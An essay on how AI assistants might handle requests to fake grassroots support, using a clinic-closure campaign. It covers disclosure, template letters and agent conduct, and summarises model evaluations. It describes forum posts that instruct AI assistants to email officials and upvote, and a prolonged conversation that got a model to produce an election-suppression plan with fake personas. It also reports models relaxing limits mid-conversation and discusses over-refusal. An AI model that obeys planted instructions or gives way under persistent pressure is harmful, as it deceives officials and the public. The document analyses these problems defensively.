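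Something like this has happened in hiring. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online job market that in April 2023 gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Before then, applicants whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back. After the launch, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which.

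Weaker writers improved their letters most, as supporters of AI help would hope. But employers responded by paying more attention to workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated a version of the same market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before AI writing tools arrived, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

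If officials react as these employers did, they may stop trusting letters from strangers and listen more to organisations they already know. That would hurt the small groups that AI help was supposed to benefit. But the comparison is limited because a job application is mainly evidence about the applicant, whereas a letter to a health board can contain useful facts whoever wrote it. Cui and colleagues also found no change in how many people employers hired overall.

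The letter calculation ignores the content of the letters, including the father's information about the bus. It also assumes that faking is equally likely whether support is wide or narrow, but people with few real supporters have more reason to fake letters, which would weaken the signal further. A board could recover much of the lost information by telephoning some of the senders. Officials don't always count letters, and the 50% is only an example because nobody knows how often campaigns fake them.

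### When people find out

Fakes can also damage trust when people discover them. If the blogger proves that five of the board's letters came from invented residents, he can plausibly dismiss the other forty-five. Harris warns that people who know about fake accounts may mistake real speakers for fakes, especially when they dislike what those speakers say. Critics of data centres face the same risk because their complaints about electricity bills became mixed up with a foreign campaign.

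Rini (2019), in *Social media disinformation and the security threat to democratic legitimacy*, argues that exposing a disinformation operation can do more harm than the original lie. Democracy depends on citizens regarding one another as sensible enough to share in governing, and this is harder once they learn that fake fellow citizens have fooled many of them. She therefore prefers preventing such operations to exposing them. Rini is writing about hostile foreign states, so her argument applies less strongly to a volunteer with fifty logins. But it still gives an assistant a reason to decline to write the letters, instead of leaving the board to discover them.

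Exposure can also hurt the cause. Walker (2014), in *The Industry Behind TurboTax's Astroturfing*, says the most deceptive campaigns often backfire because journalists and advocacy groups are likely to reveal them. This may overstate the risk, since undiscovered fakes don't appear in case studies. The secretary would also be risking other people's reputations, because if the board catches her, members who wrote honestly will look like accomplices.

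### Should an assistant choose between causes?

A friend who helps the secretary is deciding about one clinic, but an assistant with millions of users is effectively setting a policy, because it will probably treat similar requests similarly. If it writes fake letters for anyone with a convincing cause, officials everywhere will have reason to believe that faking is common, which moves them to a lower row of the table above.

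Schneier and Sanders have a good reply to this argument: highly capable models can run on a laptop, so a professional operator can switch to one that doesn't refuse. Refusals therefore work better against amateurs like the secretary than against the people who do the most damage. Amateurs can also deceive a small board, so refusals still have some value, but they can't protect public consultations on their own.

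The number of users also makes mistaken refusals more costly, so the best policy may not be the most cautious one.

An assistant could decide whether to help by judging the campaign's cause. The essay on Schneier on Security comes close to this policy when it distinguishes good from bad uses of AI by "the power dynamic". On this view, helping a citizen describe her experience to a legislator makes power more equal, while helping a corporation misrepresent the public concentrates power.

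That fits extreme cases but is hard to apply to the clinic. The secretary's group has eighty members and the blogger is one person, so the blogger might seem to be the weaker side. If a private company that rents out the clinic's building is secretly paying the group's expenses, the balance changes again. An assistant would rarely know enough to tell which side is weaker.

The assistant would also have to decide whether the clinic is worth keeping, which is the question before the board. The money might save more lives if it were spent on ambulances. An assistant that helped only the side it preferred would be campaigning, and with so many users it could influence thousands of local disputes, though no one chose it for that role.

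The assistant can check its decision by imagining the same request from the other side. If it would write a template letter for the secretary, it should also write one for the blogger's readers who want the clinic to close. It shouldn't post as fifty patients for the secretary if it wouldn't post as fifty taxpayers for the blogger. Both sides can know this rule in advance and complain when the assistant breaks it.

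Critics can fairly object that equal treatment isn't neutral in its effects. A ban on fake supporters barely hinders a company that can afford to recruit real ones. It also isn't admirable to be impartial between a just cause and a cruel one. An assistant can partly meet this objection by refusing to help either side with threats, harassment or false claims. But anyone who defends equal treatment has to accept that a good cause will sometimes lose when it could have won by cheating.

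### Letters the sender didn't write

Template letters are a hard case because a real person sends them but someone else writes them. Lyon and Maxwell reproduce a lobbying consultant's account of how his firm solicited such letters by telephone in the 1990s. Callers asked people whether they would write a letter, then offered the help of "a writer standing by". The firm varied the stamps and envelopes, and copied letters for elderly women by hand onto stationery decorated with kittens.

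These people had agreed to send a letter, so the kittens were there to make officials believe that each person had written alone, rather than to help anyone express themselves. Asking an assistant to vary fifty letters can serve either purpose, depending on whether the changes add members' own reasons or only hide the template.

Kunst and colleagues describe a modern version of this practice, in which an app sends thousands of supporters an instruction to post, with an AI-written text in each person's own style. They call this "cyborg propaganda" and argue that the main wrong may be that a hidden organiser makes one centrally planned campaign look like many independent opinions, and that who typed the words matters less.

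Kunst and colleagues would accept the favourable view of such tools only if four conditions were all met. Poor groups must be able to use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to see who wrote the central message, who paid for it and why, and they must be able to make real changes to their own texts. The organiser must be identifiable and follow the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. The researchers conclude that the commercial systems they studied meet none of these conditions.

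The secretary's mailing list does much better. Her members know who she is and what she wants, and they can rewrite the letter or ignore it. The list might still fall short on the first condition if the other side can afford much better tools. She should also tell the board that the group supplied the draft, because the board can't see her mailing list.

Being allowed to edit a draft does little for people who don't read it. On Freelancer.com, most workers sent their AI-written letters with few or no changes. *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (Antell, 2026) is a Californian's account of using a campaign website that offered to help people write to the state's attorney general, who was suing to stop Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. She typed a message thanking him for trying to block the merger, and the site's AI turned it into a request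 that he drop his opposition. Someone who sent that draft without reading it would have lobbied against her own view.

### Speaking under another name

Some people can't safely use their own names. A nurse at the clinic, for example, might fear that the health board will fire her if she criticises the closure. A rule requiring real names would silence her, even though she knows more about the clinic than most of the letter-writers.

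People can represent themselves honestly without using their legal names. Paterson distinguishes sock puppets from alternative accounts, which one person uses openly or in separate settings for reasons such as privacy. If the nurse posts as "Clinic Worker" and never uses another account in the same discussion, she hides her identity without misleading anyone about how many people are speaking. If she returns as "Worried Mum" to agree with herself, she has created a sock puppet.

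Harris adds that vulnerable people can usually protect themselves without inventing a different identity. For example, a nurse at a clinic with only three nurses might be identifiable if she describes herself as "a nurse at the clinic". She could instead call herself "someone who works in local health care", which is vague but true. If that is still too risky, she could change a detail and say that she has done so, as journalists sometimes do for their sources.

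The board would still have to decide how much weight to give an anonymous letter, because it can't check that "Clinic Worker" is one employee and not the secretary. A trusted person, such as a union officer, could tell the board that she has spoken to six members of staff who oppose the closure and fear reprisals. The board would then have a number that a known person is prepared to defend, and no employee would have to give their name.

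### Censorship and emergencies

Kunst and colleagues' most sympathetic case for coordinated AI posting involves dissidents under authoritarian governments. An assistant could use information about the censors' rules to help them express opposition in words that don't lead to arrest. Organisers could also have thousands of people post at the same moment, so that nobody has to go first and the police can't easily punish them all.

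Every speaker in that plan is real. Inventing thousands of dissidents is harder to judge, because many people who condemn lying would accept a lie to the secret police. But other citizens are also watching to judge whether it is safe to join in. If one operator runs ten thousand accounts, they may go to a square expecting ten thousand people and find fifty, along with a line of soldiers.

The exception would also be easy to abuse. Kunst and colleagues point out that governments could use the same tools to fake displays of loyalty, and their agents could pose as dissidents when asking an assistant for help. An assistant can do much more for people under censorship by helping with careful wording, translation and protecting their identities than by faking the size of their support. In rare situations, faked support might save lives, but an assistant probably could not recognise those situations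 from a conversation.

Urgent safety information raises a similar problem. Suppose the town's water is contaminated, the official warning is on the forum's back page, and the secretary wants her agent to upvote it from all fifty accounts. The warning is true, every reader needs it, and a few early votes could bring it a much larger audience. Fifty false votes look like a small wrong compared with the harm of someone drinking the water.

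Something other than fake votes would usually work in time. She could post the warning herself with a link to the source, ask the moderators to pin it, or get members to ring their neighbours. If nothing else would work in time, it is hard to deny that the votes would do more good than harm. But an assistant often can't confirm that there is an emergency, and anyone who wants fake votes has a reason to claim there is one.

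Inventing witnesses is worse than casting false votes here. Fifty fake posts with the words "my children are ill too" would look like independent evidence of an outbreak, and might draw doctors or water tankers to the wrong streets. If residents later found out the posts were fake, some might ignore the next warning.

### How much disclosure repairs

Telling people who is behind a campaign removes a lot of the deception. If fifty posts all began with "one person wrote and posted all of these", no careful reader would think that fifty residents had written them. The secretary would then have little reason to post more than one.

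Less careful readers could still overrate the support. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were equally confident in a true consensus, where sources had independent evidence, and a false one, where they all relied on the same evidence. According to RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, true consensus became more convincing when people understood that pollsters had gathered their evidence independently, but people still didn't discount the false consensus entirely.

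A label has to explain what the sources have in common, and even a good one may work only partly. The kind of AI label the EU requires doesn't explain this. A resident who sends a template letter can tell the board what it needs to know by adding, "The residents' group drafted this letter, and I have read it and agree with it," but an upvote can't include such an explanation.

Disclosure also does not prevent harms that don't depend on deception, such as flooding the blogger's page under real names or publishing a family's medical details without consent.

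Lyon and Maxwell show that officials would benefit if companies had to disclose what they spend on astroturfing, but a company could then switch to a "bear hug", in which it openly pays a critical group to change its lobbying. If a hospital chain publicly sponsored a patients' charity on condition that the charity said nothing about the clinic, everyone could know about the money, but the board still wouldn't hear what the charity thought.

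## How should the assistant answer each kind of request?

An assistant can handle most of the clinic secretary's requests without deciding whether the clinic should stay open. It needs answers to six questions, and it can often find most of the answers in the conversation.

1. Does each message stand for a real person who has agreed to it?
2. Will the audience take the number of messages as evidence of support?
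3. Are the messages honest about who organised and paid for them?
4. Does the venue allow automation?
5. Is the campaign aimed at a particular person?
6. Did the instruction come from the user?

When an assistant learns that the people signing a set of letters are fictional, it should find out how the letters will be used before deciding whether to refuse. Letters from fifty invented residents would mislead a health board that counts letters from the public, but nobody would be misled if a teacher used them in a lesson on astroturfing or the board's clerk used them to test software that groups duplicates.

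Some of these problems can be fixed by changing the method. For example, if the forum bans automation, the secretary can click the button herself. But no change of method will fix a campaign that aims to drive the blogger off the forum.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) favors good judgment over fixed rules in most situations. It says firm rules make more sense where mistakes would be very serious, or where people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. The second reason supports a firm rule against speaking to the board as invented residents, because without one, anyone with a moving enough cause could argue the assistant out of refusing. Most of the other questions, such as how many posts a week are too many, need judgment.

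### Asking, drafting and posting

The assistant should ask a question only if the answer would change what it does. A letter in the secretary's own name doesn't depend on the mailing list, so the assistant should write it without asking. Before it writes fifty letters, it should ask whether the members named in them will see them, unless she has already said so. One question is normally enough, and the assistant can include a first draft with it.

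The question is useful even though a dishonest user can lie in reply. An honest organiser may have assumed that joining a mailing list counts as approving a letter, and the question gives her a chance to correct the mistake before anything goes out.

An assistant has more latitude when drafting than when posting because a person still has to decide what to do with a draft. When an agent submits a letter to a board, the board may read it before any resident does. An agent that posts can also see more of the campaign, so it should check more.

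OpenAI makes a similar distinction for election campaigns. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow people to use ChatGPT to help edit a speech or script that a person will deliver, but not to automate campaign outreach.

That extra latitude does not cover writing fifty drafts that the secretary has said she will post through fifty logins. By writing them, the assistant would be helping with the deception, even if she does all the posting.

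### Requests (a) and (b): one letter and a template

For request (a), the assistant should write the letter and make it as one-sided as the secretary wants, because she is a real person speaking for herself. The answer would change if she wanted to sign as someone else, such as a doctor at the clinic, or to threaten a board member.

The main risk is that the assistant will invent details. Murphy (2025), in *AI and letters to your MP*, published a ChatGPT prompt that British readers could use to write to their member of parliament, along with a letter it produced. The letter mentioned a parliamentary group, and Murphy noted that he still had to check that the group existed. In the secretary's letter, the assistant should leave a blank for anything it doesn't know, such as the time of the last bus.

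The assistant should write the template in request (b) too, with a line stating that the residents' group drafted it. Members can change it, ignore it or send it as it stands. The answer could depend on where they plan to send it. WriteToThem, a free British website for contacting politicians, doesn't let campaigners supply text to paste. Under its *Campaigning* terms, the site filters out most near-identical messages and tells the senders that the organiser broke its rules. A secretary who used the site without knowing this could annoy her members, and their messages might not reach any politicians.

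WriteToThem's *Building big impact locally* recommends giving supporters a short list of points to put in their own words, which it calls "prompts, not paragraphs." It suggests asking them why the issue matters to them, whether they have always cared about it, and what they have in common with their representative. It warns that fewer people will write. Campaigners who measure success by the number of messages sent may not accept that, but the approach suits the clinic because the board learns most from letters with new facts.

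An assistant could turn the secretary's request into a members' toolkit with these parts:

- a half-page of facts about the closure, each with its source
- the board's address, the deadline and the decision it has to make
- a sample letter, marked as a sample
- four questions: When did you last use the clinic? How would you get to the next one? What would that cost you in time or money? What do you want the board to do?
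- a sentence members can add if they used the sample or an AI assistant

Power for People campaigned this way for a Local Electricity Bill in the UK. According to WriteToThem's *Successes and impact*, it gave supporters the facts, asked them to write in their own words and went on to win the backing of hundreds of members of parliament and local authorities. The letters were the last step in a longer campaign, so they may not be the main reason for that support. SMK (2025), a British organisation that trains campaigners, is more cautious and expects personal emails to help local groups most, because politicians' offices may still group personal emails about a national issue and send a standard reply.

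### If someone else is paying

A template that would be fine from the residents' group could mislead the board if it had a hidden sponsor. In July 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Ashley Smith of Knoxville, Tennessee, asking her to support the licence-plate cameras that the company Flock had installed locally. The group offered to have AI draft her email to officials. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the text included little information about the campaign's origins in a partnership between the group and Flock. The group says it designed and ran the campaign independently.

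Smith noticed that she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras. That alone isn't dishonest, since an advocacy group doesn't have to write its opponents' letters, just as the clinic secretary doesn't have to write the blogger's. But residents could have judged the offer more easily if they had known the camera company was involved. Smith wrote her own angry email to officials, and the county commission voted in August to cancel the Flock contract.

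Public relations firms have had rules about hidden sponsors for years. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) requires its members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent, and lists letter-writing campaigns for undisclosed interest groups as an example of improper conduct. PRSA's *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups* (2008) adds that helping such groups is malpractice even when it is legal. The International Public Relations Association forbids members to create or use an organisation that claims to serve one cause but actually serves an undisclosed interest.

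These codes bind members of the two associations, not volunteers. An assistant can still apply the same standard to anyone, because the board's need to know who is paying doesn't depend on the organiser's job. The assistant doesn't have to investigate every residents' group's finances. But if the secretary mentions that the clinic's landlord is paying for the campaign and asks the assistant to leave that out, it should offer to write a version of the template that names the landlord.

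### Request (c): fifty letters for fifty members

The assistant should help with request (c) if each member sees and approves the final text. It should write a personal letter for any member whose comments the secretary has supplied. For the other members, it can write two plain sentences opposing the closure and leave a space for the member to fill in, or give the secretary the four questions to forward. It shouldn't invent personal details, such as an asthmatic son, to make a letter more interesting.

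A suitable reply would be: "I can write these letters as drafts for each member to check and send. Will every member see their letter before it goes out? I've written the twelve where you gave me the member's own reason, and here are four questions for the rest."

Resistbot's *Introducing the AI Writer* (2023) describes an early version of this arrangement. Resistbot, a US service for writing to officials, asks the user for a news article or bill number and a sentence or two explaining their position. Its AI drafts a letter from that, and the user can then ask for changes or approve it, so both the opinion and the decision to send come from the user.

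A tool that skips the last check can get the opinion itself wrong. The website of Neighbors for Strong Communities, the group that had texted Smith, turned Rachel Antell's objection to the Paramount merger into a letter supporting it. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) reports that a spokesman for the group conceded this "should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards against invented personal details. Antell wants the group to check its earlier letters and contact everyone who took part. An assistant working for the secretary could avoid the problem by putting each member's original words beside the draft.

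If an agent helps with sending, it should email each draft to the member, who can send it from their own account. It shouldn't log in to fifty inboxes with passwords the secretary has collected. Anthropic forbids agents to use another person's stored credentials without authorisation, and a member who gave the secretary a password for some other purpose hasn't authorised this. The agent should also keep a list of who approved what. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the Southern California air district said that comments submitted on people's behalf can be difficult to verify, and such a list would help the clinic's board verify them.

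Often, though, the assistant will have only the secretary's word that the members exist. In the earlier example, 100 people each ask for fifty letters, and eighty are honest organisers while twenty are operators with fake accounts. Suppose six operators give up or admit the plan when the assistant asks about approval, eight more don't bother to make up fifty personal reasons, and fifteen honest organisers can't collect their members' reasons in time. These numbers are invented, like the original ones.

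| Assistant's response | Honest groups that get fifty personal letters | Operators who get them | False letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write them at once | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Ask about approval, then write | 80 | 14 | 700 |
| Ask, and write only from members' own reasons | 65 | 6 | 300 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the third response, the other fifteen honest groups still get a template and the questions. An honest group can collect real reasons from willing members with one email, whereas an operator has to make them up. That difference may not last, because the operator can have another assistant invent the reasons. But requiring real reasons also makes honest letters more useful to the board, so the requirement is worth keeping even if it stops few operators.

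Reasonable people disagree about this answer. Someone who cares most about the board's trust in its mail might give the secretary only the toolkit and let each member write alone or with their own assistant, though that would leave out members who don't use an assistant. Others would write all fifty letters at once because they hold the secretary responsible for what she tells the assistant. The assistant should also consider the facts of the request. Fifty letters are plausible for a group with eighty members, but five thousand would need an explanation.

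The developer's rules may already determine the answer. OpenAI bars individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one. The rule covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, so ChatGPT would have to decline request (c) if the town were voting on a measure to fund the clinic. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's ban on lobbying covers a letter to a health board.

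### Requests (d), (e) and (f): posts, accounts and likes

In request (d), the secretary is honest about who she is, but she wants to post the same appeal several times a day. The assistant should instead offer her a schedule for the group's named account in which each post adds something new.

| Before the vote | Where | What to post |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Town forum | What the closure plan proposes, with a link |
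| 10 days | Town forum | One patient's story, with her permission |
| 7 days | Under a newspaper story about the clinic | A reply to the argument about cost |
| 2 days | Town forum | The time of the meeting and how to attend |

An agent can publish these posts itself if the forum allows automation and the secretary has approved the text. It could post more often if the forum's moderators had set up a daily thread about the closure. The assistant might tell her: "Posting the same appeal several times a day will probably annoy people and may break the forum's rules. I've planned four posts for the group's account, each with something new. Shall I schedule them?"

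For request (e), the assistant should refuse to write as fifty residents or post through the fifty accounts, because each letter would present the board with a supporter who doesn't exist. It should refuse even if the user claims that everything in the letters is true. If the accounts turn out to belong to fifty members who want to take part, the assistant can treat this as request (c).

The refusal can be short and doesn't need to accuse her of anything: "I can't write these as fifty different residents, because the board would think fifty people had written. I can help you get real signatures before the deadline. Here is a petition and a message asking members to sign it."

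One openly signed petition would show support without the deception of the fifty accounts. It should state who organised it and what signers are asking for, and give each signer one line. WriteToThem's *Running a campaign* directs people who want to collect signatures to petition websites, because WriteToThem is for individual letters. The secretary could ask for postcodes to show that the signers are local. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant quoted by Planning Magazine, recommends small checks of this kind because heavier ones can put people off. The secretary should send the names and postcodes to the board rather than post them on the forum.

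Petitions can also carry legal weight. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites a September count in which 31 of 38 local US ballot measures on data centres had qualified through citizens' petitions. Sanchez thinks a ballot is probably the most verified form of public comment, since each voter is registered and counted once. The clinic's supporters may not be able to get a measure on the ballot, but they can still collect one checkable name per person.

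In request (f), if the secretary means her own account, the agent can like a post she has chosen, provided the forum allows automated likes. If it doesn't, she can like the post herself. The agent should not add likes or votes from accounts she opened for the purpose, because other readers would take them for other people's opinions. Replies should come from the group's account and respond to the post's argument.

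If the agent has access to only one account, it doesn't need to ask what the user meant. If it has access to several, it could reply: "I'll use your own account to like the three posts you picked. I won't use the other accounts, since that would make one person look like several. Would you like a note telling members where the discussion is?" The note should point members to the thread without asking them to vote together, because some sites ban coordinated voting even by real people.

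### Request (g): the blogger

The assistant should refuse to help flood the blogger's page, even if real members would post every comment under their own names. The purpose is to bury one person's argument, and fifty honest comments can do that as well as fake ones. The assistant should instead help the secretary write one good reply about what the clinic costs and the effects of closing it.

The assistant can also help her report a comment that breaks the forum's rules. She should file one accurate report that quotes the comment and names the rule. Fifty members reporting the same comment would give the moderators no new information. The assistant could answer: "I'll help you report the comment that gives out a member's phone number. The post about costs doesn't seem to break a rule, so I'd reply to it instead. I've drafted a reply with the board's own figures."

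The situation would be more urgent if the blogger had threatened someone or published a patient's records. The assistant should then help save the evidence and contact the moderators and, if necessary, the police. It still shouldn't investigate the blogger's private life. Anthropic's policy forbids compiling information about people to harass or intimidate them.

Public officials are different because answering the public is part of their job. Fifty members may properly write to the chair of the health board at her office about a decision she is about to make. The assistant should object if the secretary asks for the chair's home address or wants fifty people to ring her at night.

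### Request (h): instructions from posts and other agents

In request (h), the secretary asked only for a summary of the week's discussion. The agent should treat a call to action in a post as part of the material it is summarizing. It should tell her about the call and let her decide whether to act on it.

The summary might include: "Two posts tell AI assistants to email the health board and upvote the thread. I haven't done either. If you want to write to the board yourself, I can help with a letter."

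The assistant should treat a message from a neighbour's agent the same way, however friendly it is. If the neighbour's agent says the whole street has agreed to write, the assistant should pass this on to its user as a claim. It should check any useful facts, such as a new deadline, on the board's website. It shouldn't forward the appeal to other agents on its own initiative, since their owners may never see it.

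Once the secretary reads the appeal and decides to act, the instruction comes from her, and the agent can handle it as request (a) or (f). She could also give permission in advance, for example by telling her agent to accept meeting times from the neighbour's agent. That permission would cover scheduling but not letters to officials.

Some public bodies may get the power to disregard comments that no person decided to send. A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would make clear that AI systems and autonomous agents are not "members of the public" under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws. Planning Magazine reports that the bill would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Such a rule could also exclude the father's letter, as a filter for AI text could.

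### When an agent discovers fake accounts midway

Suppose the secretary tells her agent that fifty members approved their letters and asks it to submit them through the board's website. After submitting twelve, the agent notices that every confirmation email goes to the same inbox, and that someone created all fifty addresses last Tuesday.

The agent should stop sending, keep a record of what it has done and tell the secretary. There could be an innocent explanation, so the agent could write: "I've paused after twelve letters because all the confirmations are going to one inbox. Did you set up these addresses for members who don't use email? If so, please tell me how I can confirm with them, and I'll continue with those who agree."

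If the members are real and confirm their letters, the agent can finish sending them, perhaps with a note to the board about the shared inbox. If she admits the members are invented, the agent should not send the other thirty-eight letters, directly or indirectly. It should also offer to help her withdraw the first twelve, since the board may already be counting them.

Whether the agent should also warn the board directly is a harder question. The board has an interest in knowing, and the agent helped to mislead it. But the agent could have misread the evidence, and users would struggle to trust an assistant that might report them over a suspicion. For a small local consultation, it seems better for the agent to stop, urge her to correct the record and refuse to cover anything up. People who put more weight on the board's interests could reasonably want the agent to do more.

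An agent can limit the damage by checking early. If it sends three of twelve letters and checks the responses before sending the rest, it may have to withdraw only three.

### Refusing too much and noticing too little

An assistant can also fail by treating ordinary campaigning as suspicious. Honest requests often include phrases such as "fifty letters" and "pressure the board". An assistant over-refuses if it demands a membership list before writing a template, softens a letter that the user wanted to be partisan, or lectures a volunteer on astroturfing. Askell and Carlsmith reject help given in a "refuse-if-in-doubt way".

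Established campaign groups use AI for routine work. For example, 38 Degrees, a British campaigning organisation, may have AI shorten a paragraph or suggest a subject line, while staff write, edit and check every email (Priestley, 2026, *How does 38 Degrees use AI in our communications?*).

Refusals also affect who gets heard. Sanchez cites a study of 115 California cities that found that people who speak at public hearings are older, whiter, more male and more likely to own their homes than their neighbours. A parent on a night shift who can't attend the clinic meeting might still send a letter if someone helped with it.

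The opposite mistake is to help with a harmful plan because each step looks harmless. Someone might ask for the following, one at a time:

1. Fifty surnames common in the town.
2. A short biography for each person.
3. A letter about the clinic in each person's voice.
4. A program that submits the letters at irregular times over three days.

A novelist could want the first two, and a newsletter editor could want a program that spreads out emails. Together with the letters, though, these requests suggest that the user plans to write to the board as fifty fake residents. The assistant should ask about the purpose by the third request and refuse the fourth unless the answer points to a different plan. It should judge each request by everything it already knows from the conversation, even if the user changes the wording. Calling the residents "sample personas" doesn't change the plan if the user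 still intends to send their letters to the board.

Honest organisers can make this mistake too. PRNEWS's *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025*, by a PRSA board member who worked on the guidelines, warns that a communications team could "accidentally" create an astroturf campaign if AI-generated letters mislead legislators about public opinion. Many teams have no rules to prevent this. PRSA's *Ethically Navigating the Waves of AI Integration* cites a 2025 survey by an international alliance of public relations bodies, in which 38% of organisations said they had no guidelines on responsible AI use and 39.4% said they had some.

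### Should a letter mention AI?

Campaigners also disagree about whether someone who sincerely means a letter should have to disclose that AI helped write it. Under PRSA's 2025 guidelines, as PRNEWS describes them, disclosure may not always be necessary if a person has meaningfully shaped the final text. Their test is whether the use of AI could affect trust or the audience's understanding.

If a father had corrected letter 17 and added the bus times, the board would learn little about his views from the label, and a clerk might take him less seriously because of it. The board would have more reason to want to know if all fifty letters came from one tool, because it might otherwise assume from their different wording that fifty people had each written a letter from scratch.

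Murphy's prompt raises the same issue. He considers it a great strength that no two readers will get identical letters. The readers are real and run the prompt themselves, so this is much closer to request (c) than to request (e). But if a reader adds nothing personal, the variety comes from the software and makes the letters look more independent than they are. An assistant given such a prompt should write the letter, ask the reader for one reason of their own, and suggest a sentence saying that the letter began with a campaign's prompt. The reader can decline both and still have the letter.

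## How can an assistant's behaviour be tested?

An assistant that declines to write as fifty invented residents today may agree tomorrow, because a language model's answers vary between runs and with small changes in wording. A tester therefore needs many conversations and a rule for scoring them. The test should also include honest requests, since otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score.

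### Auditing models against their own rules

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 models from six developers followed published rules. They split three documents into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from rules that Google researchers wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. For each statement, they used GPT-4.1 to generate situations in which a model might break the rule and turn them into prompts. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, chosen to draw out both good and bad answers.

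Their main measure, three-way consistency, compares a developer's rules, the answers of that developer's model, and the model's own judgment of whether those answers follow the rules. If GPT-4.1 answers 20 prompts about one of OpenAI's rules and judges that 15 of its answers comply, the score is 0.75. The idea is that a model should at least satisfy its own developer's rules when it judges its own answers.

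Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. A high score can be misleading, because a model that misapplies a rule in its answer may make the same mistake when grading that answer. But Ahmed and colleagues got similar results when they averaged the verdicts of judge models from all three companies, so models' bias towards their own answers probably doesn't explain much of the ranking.

GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including the rule on avoiding political manipulation. That rule was the closest the audit came to testing fake campaigns, though it didn't clearly cover invented supporters. The score for any one rule is also rough, because the audit used only 20 prompts per statement. An observed 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

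Newer models have replaced all 16, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten the documents. The method is still useful, although it suits short rules better than Anthropic's current constitution, which relies more on judgment.

### Election and influence tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a more direct test of Claude for this kind of misuse, using 600 single prompts. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

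Both models did worse in longer conversations, in which simulated users worked step by step towards an influence operation that used fake personas or deceptive amplification. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations and Opus 4.7 in 94%.

In July 2026, Anthropic added a test of long conversations about elections to the system card for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The test had 12 scenarios, such as targeting voters by personality or cloning an official's voice, and Anthropic ran each one ten times, varying the user and the conversation length. The table gives the results from the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. They are for the models alone, without the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer app.

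| Model | Harmful single prompts handled safely | Honest single prompts refused | Long conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% |

The single prompts are now too easy to show differences between models. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% on them, failing one prompt in 300. In the longer conversations, every model still failed about one time in ten.

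The September card also introduced a set of conversations about influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user, following an expert's description of that person's goals and tactics, and gradually reveals the deceptive purpose. Many of the tasks look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing copy. This is realistic, because much of the work on the Malaysian election platform described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also looked ordinary.

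Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging for one social media campaign. It declined to write a coordinated posting schedule or fill in invented account histories, which would have made the accounts look independent. But it sometimes helped before it had found out what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in the influence conversations. It also scored slightly lower on the election tests, though the difference was within the margin of error.

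These averages also understate what a persistent user can get. If a model fails in 6% of conversations, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰). *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a prolonged conversation in which the magazine Transformer got the older Opus 4.6 to produce an 11-page plan to discourage Americans from voting, with 135 convincing fake TikTok personas and another 3,000 accounts to flood comment sections. One such conversation shows how serious a failure can be, but not how often the model fails.

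### Tests in which the model acts

Those tests assess what a model writes. AgentHarm (2024), an early benchmark for agents, gave models simulated tools and 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. It scored both whether an agent refused a task and how far it got.

Anthropic uses 112 harmful tasks to test agents that operate a computer. The tasks cover surveillance, spreading harmful content and what Anthropic calls scaled abuse. Without extra safeguards, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%.

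Of Anthropic's tests, the influence campaign test is the closest to a fake grassroots movement. The model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on several simulated social media platforms, with tools to open or buy accounts, post, and track results. One scenario is an astroturfing campaign to lower turnout for a candidate, and the other is a campaign to inflame divisions between groups. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post. For Opus 5, Anthropic made the simulation more realistic, so the model has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts.

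Anthropic runs this test mainly on versions of its models with reduced safety training, to find out what the models are capable of. It runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

| Model with reduced safety training | Lowering turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
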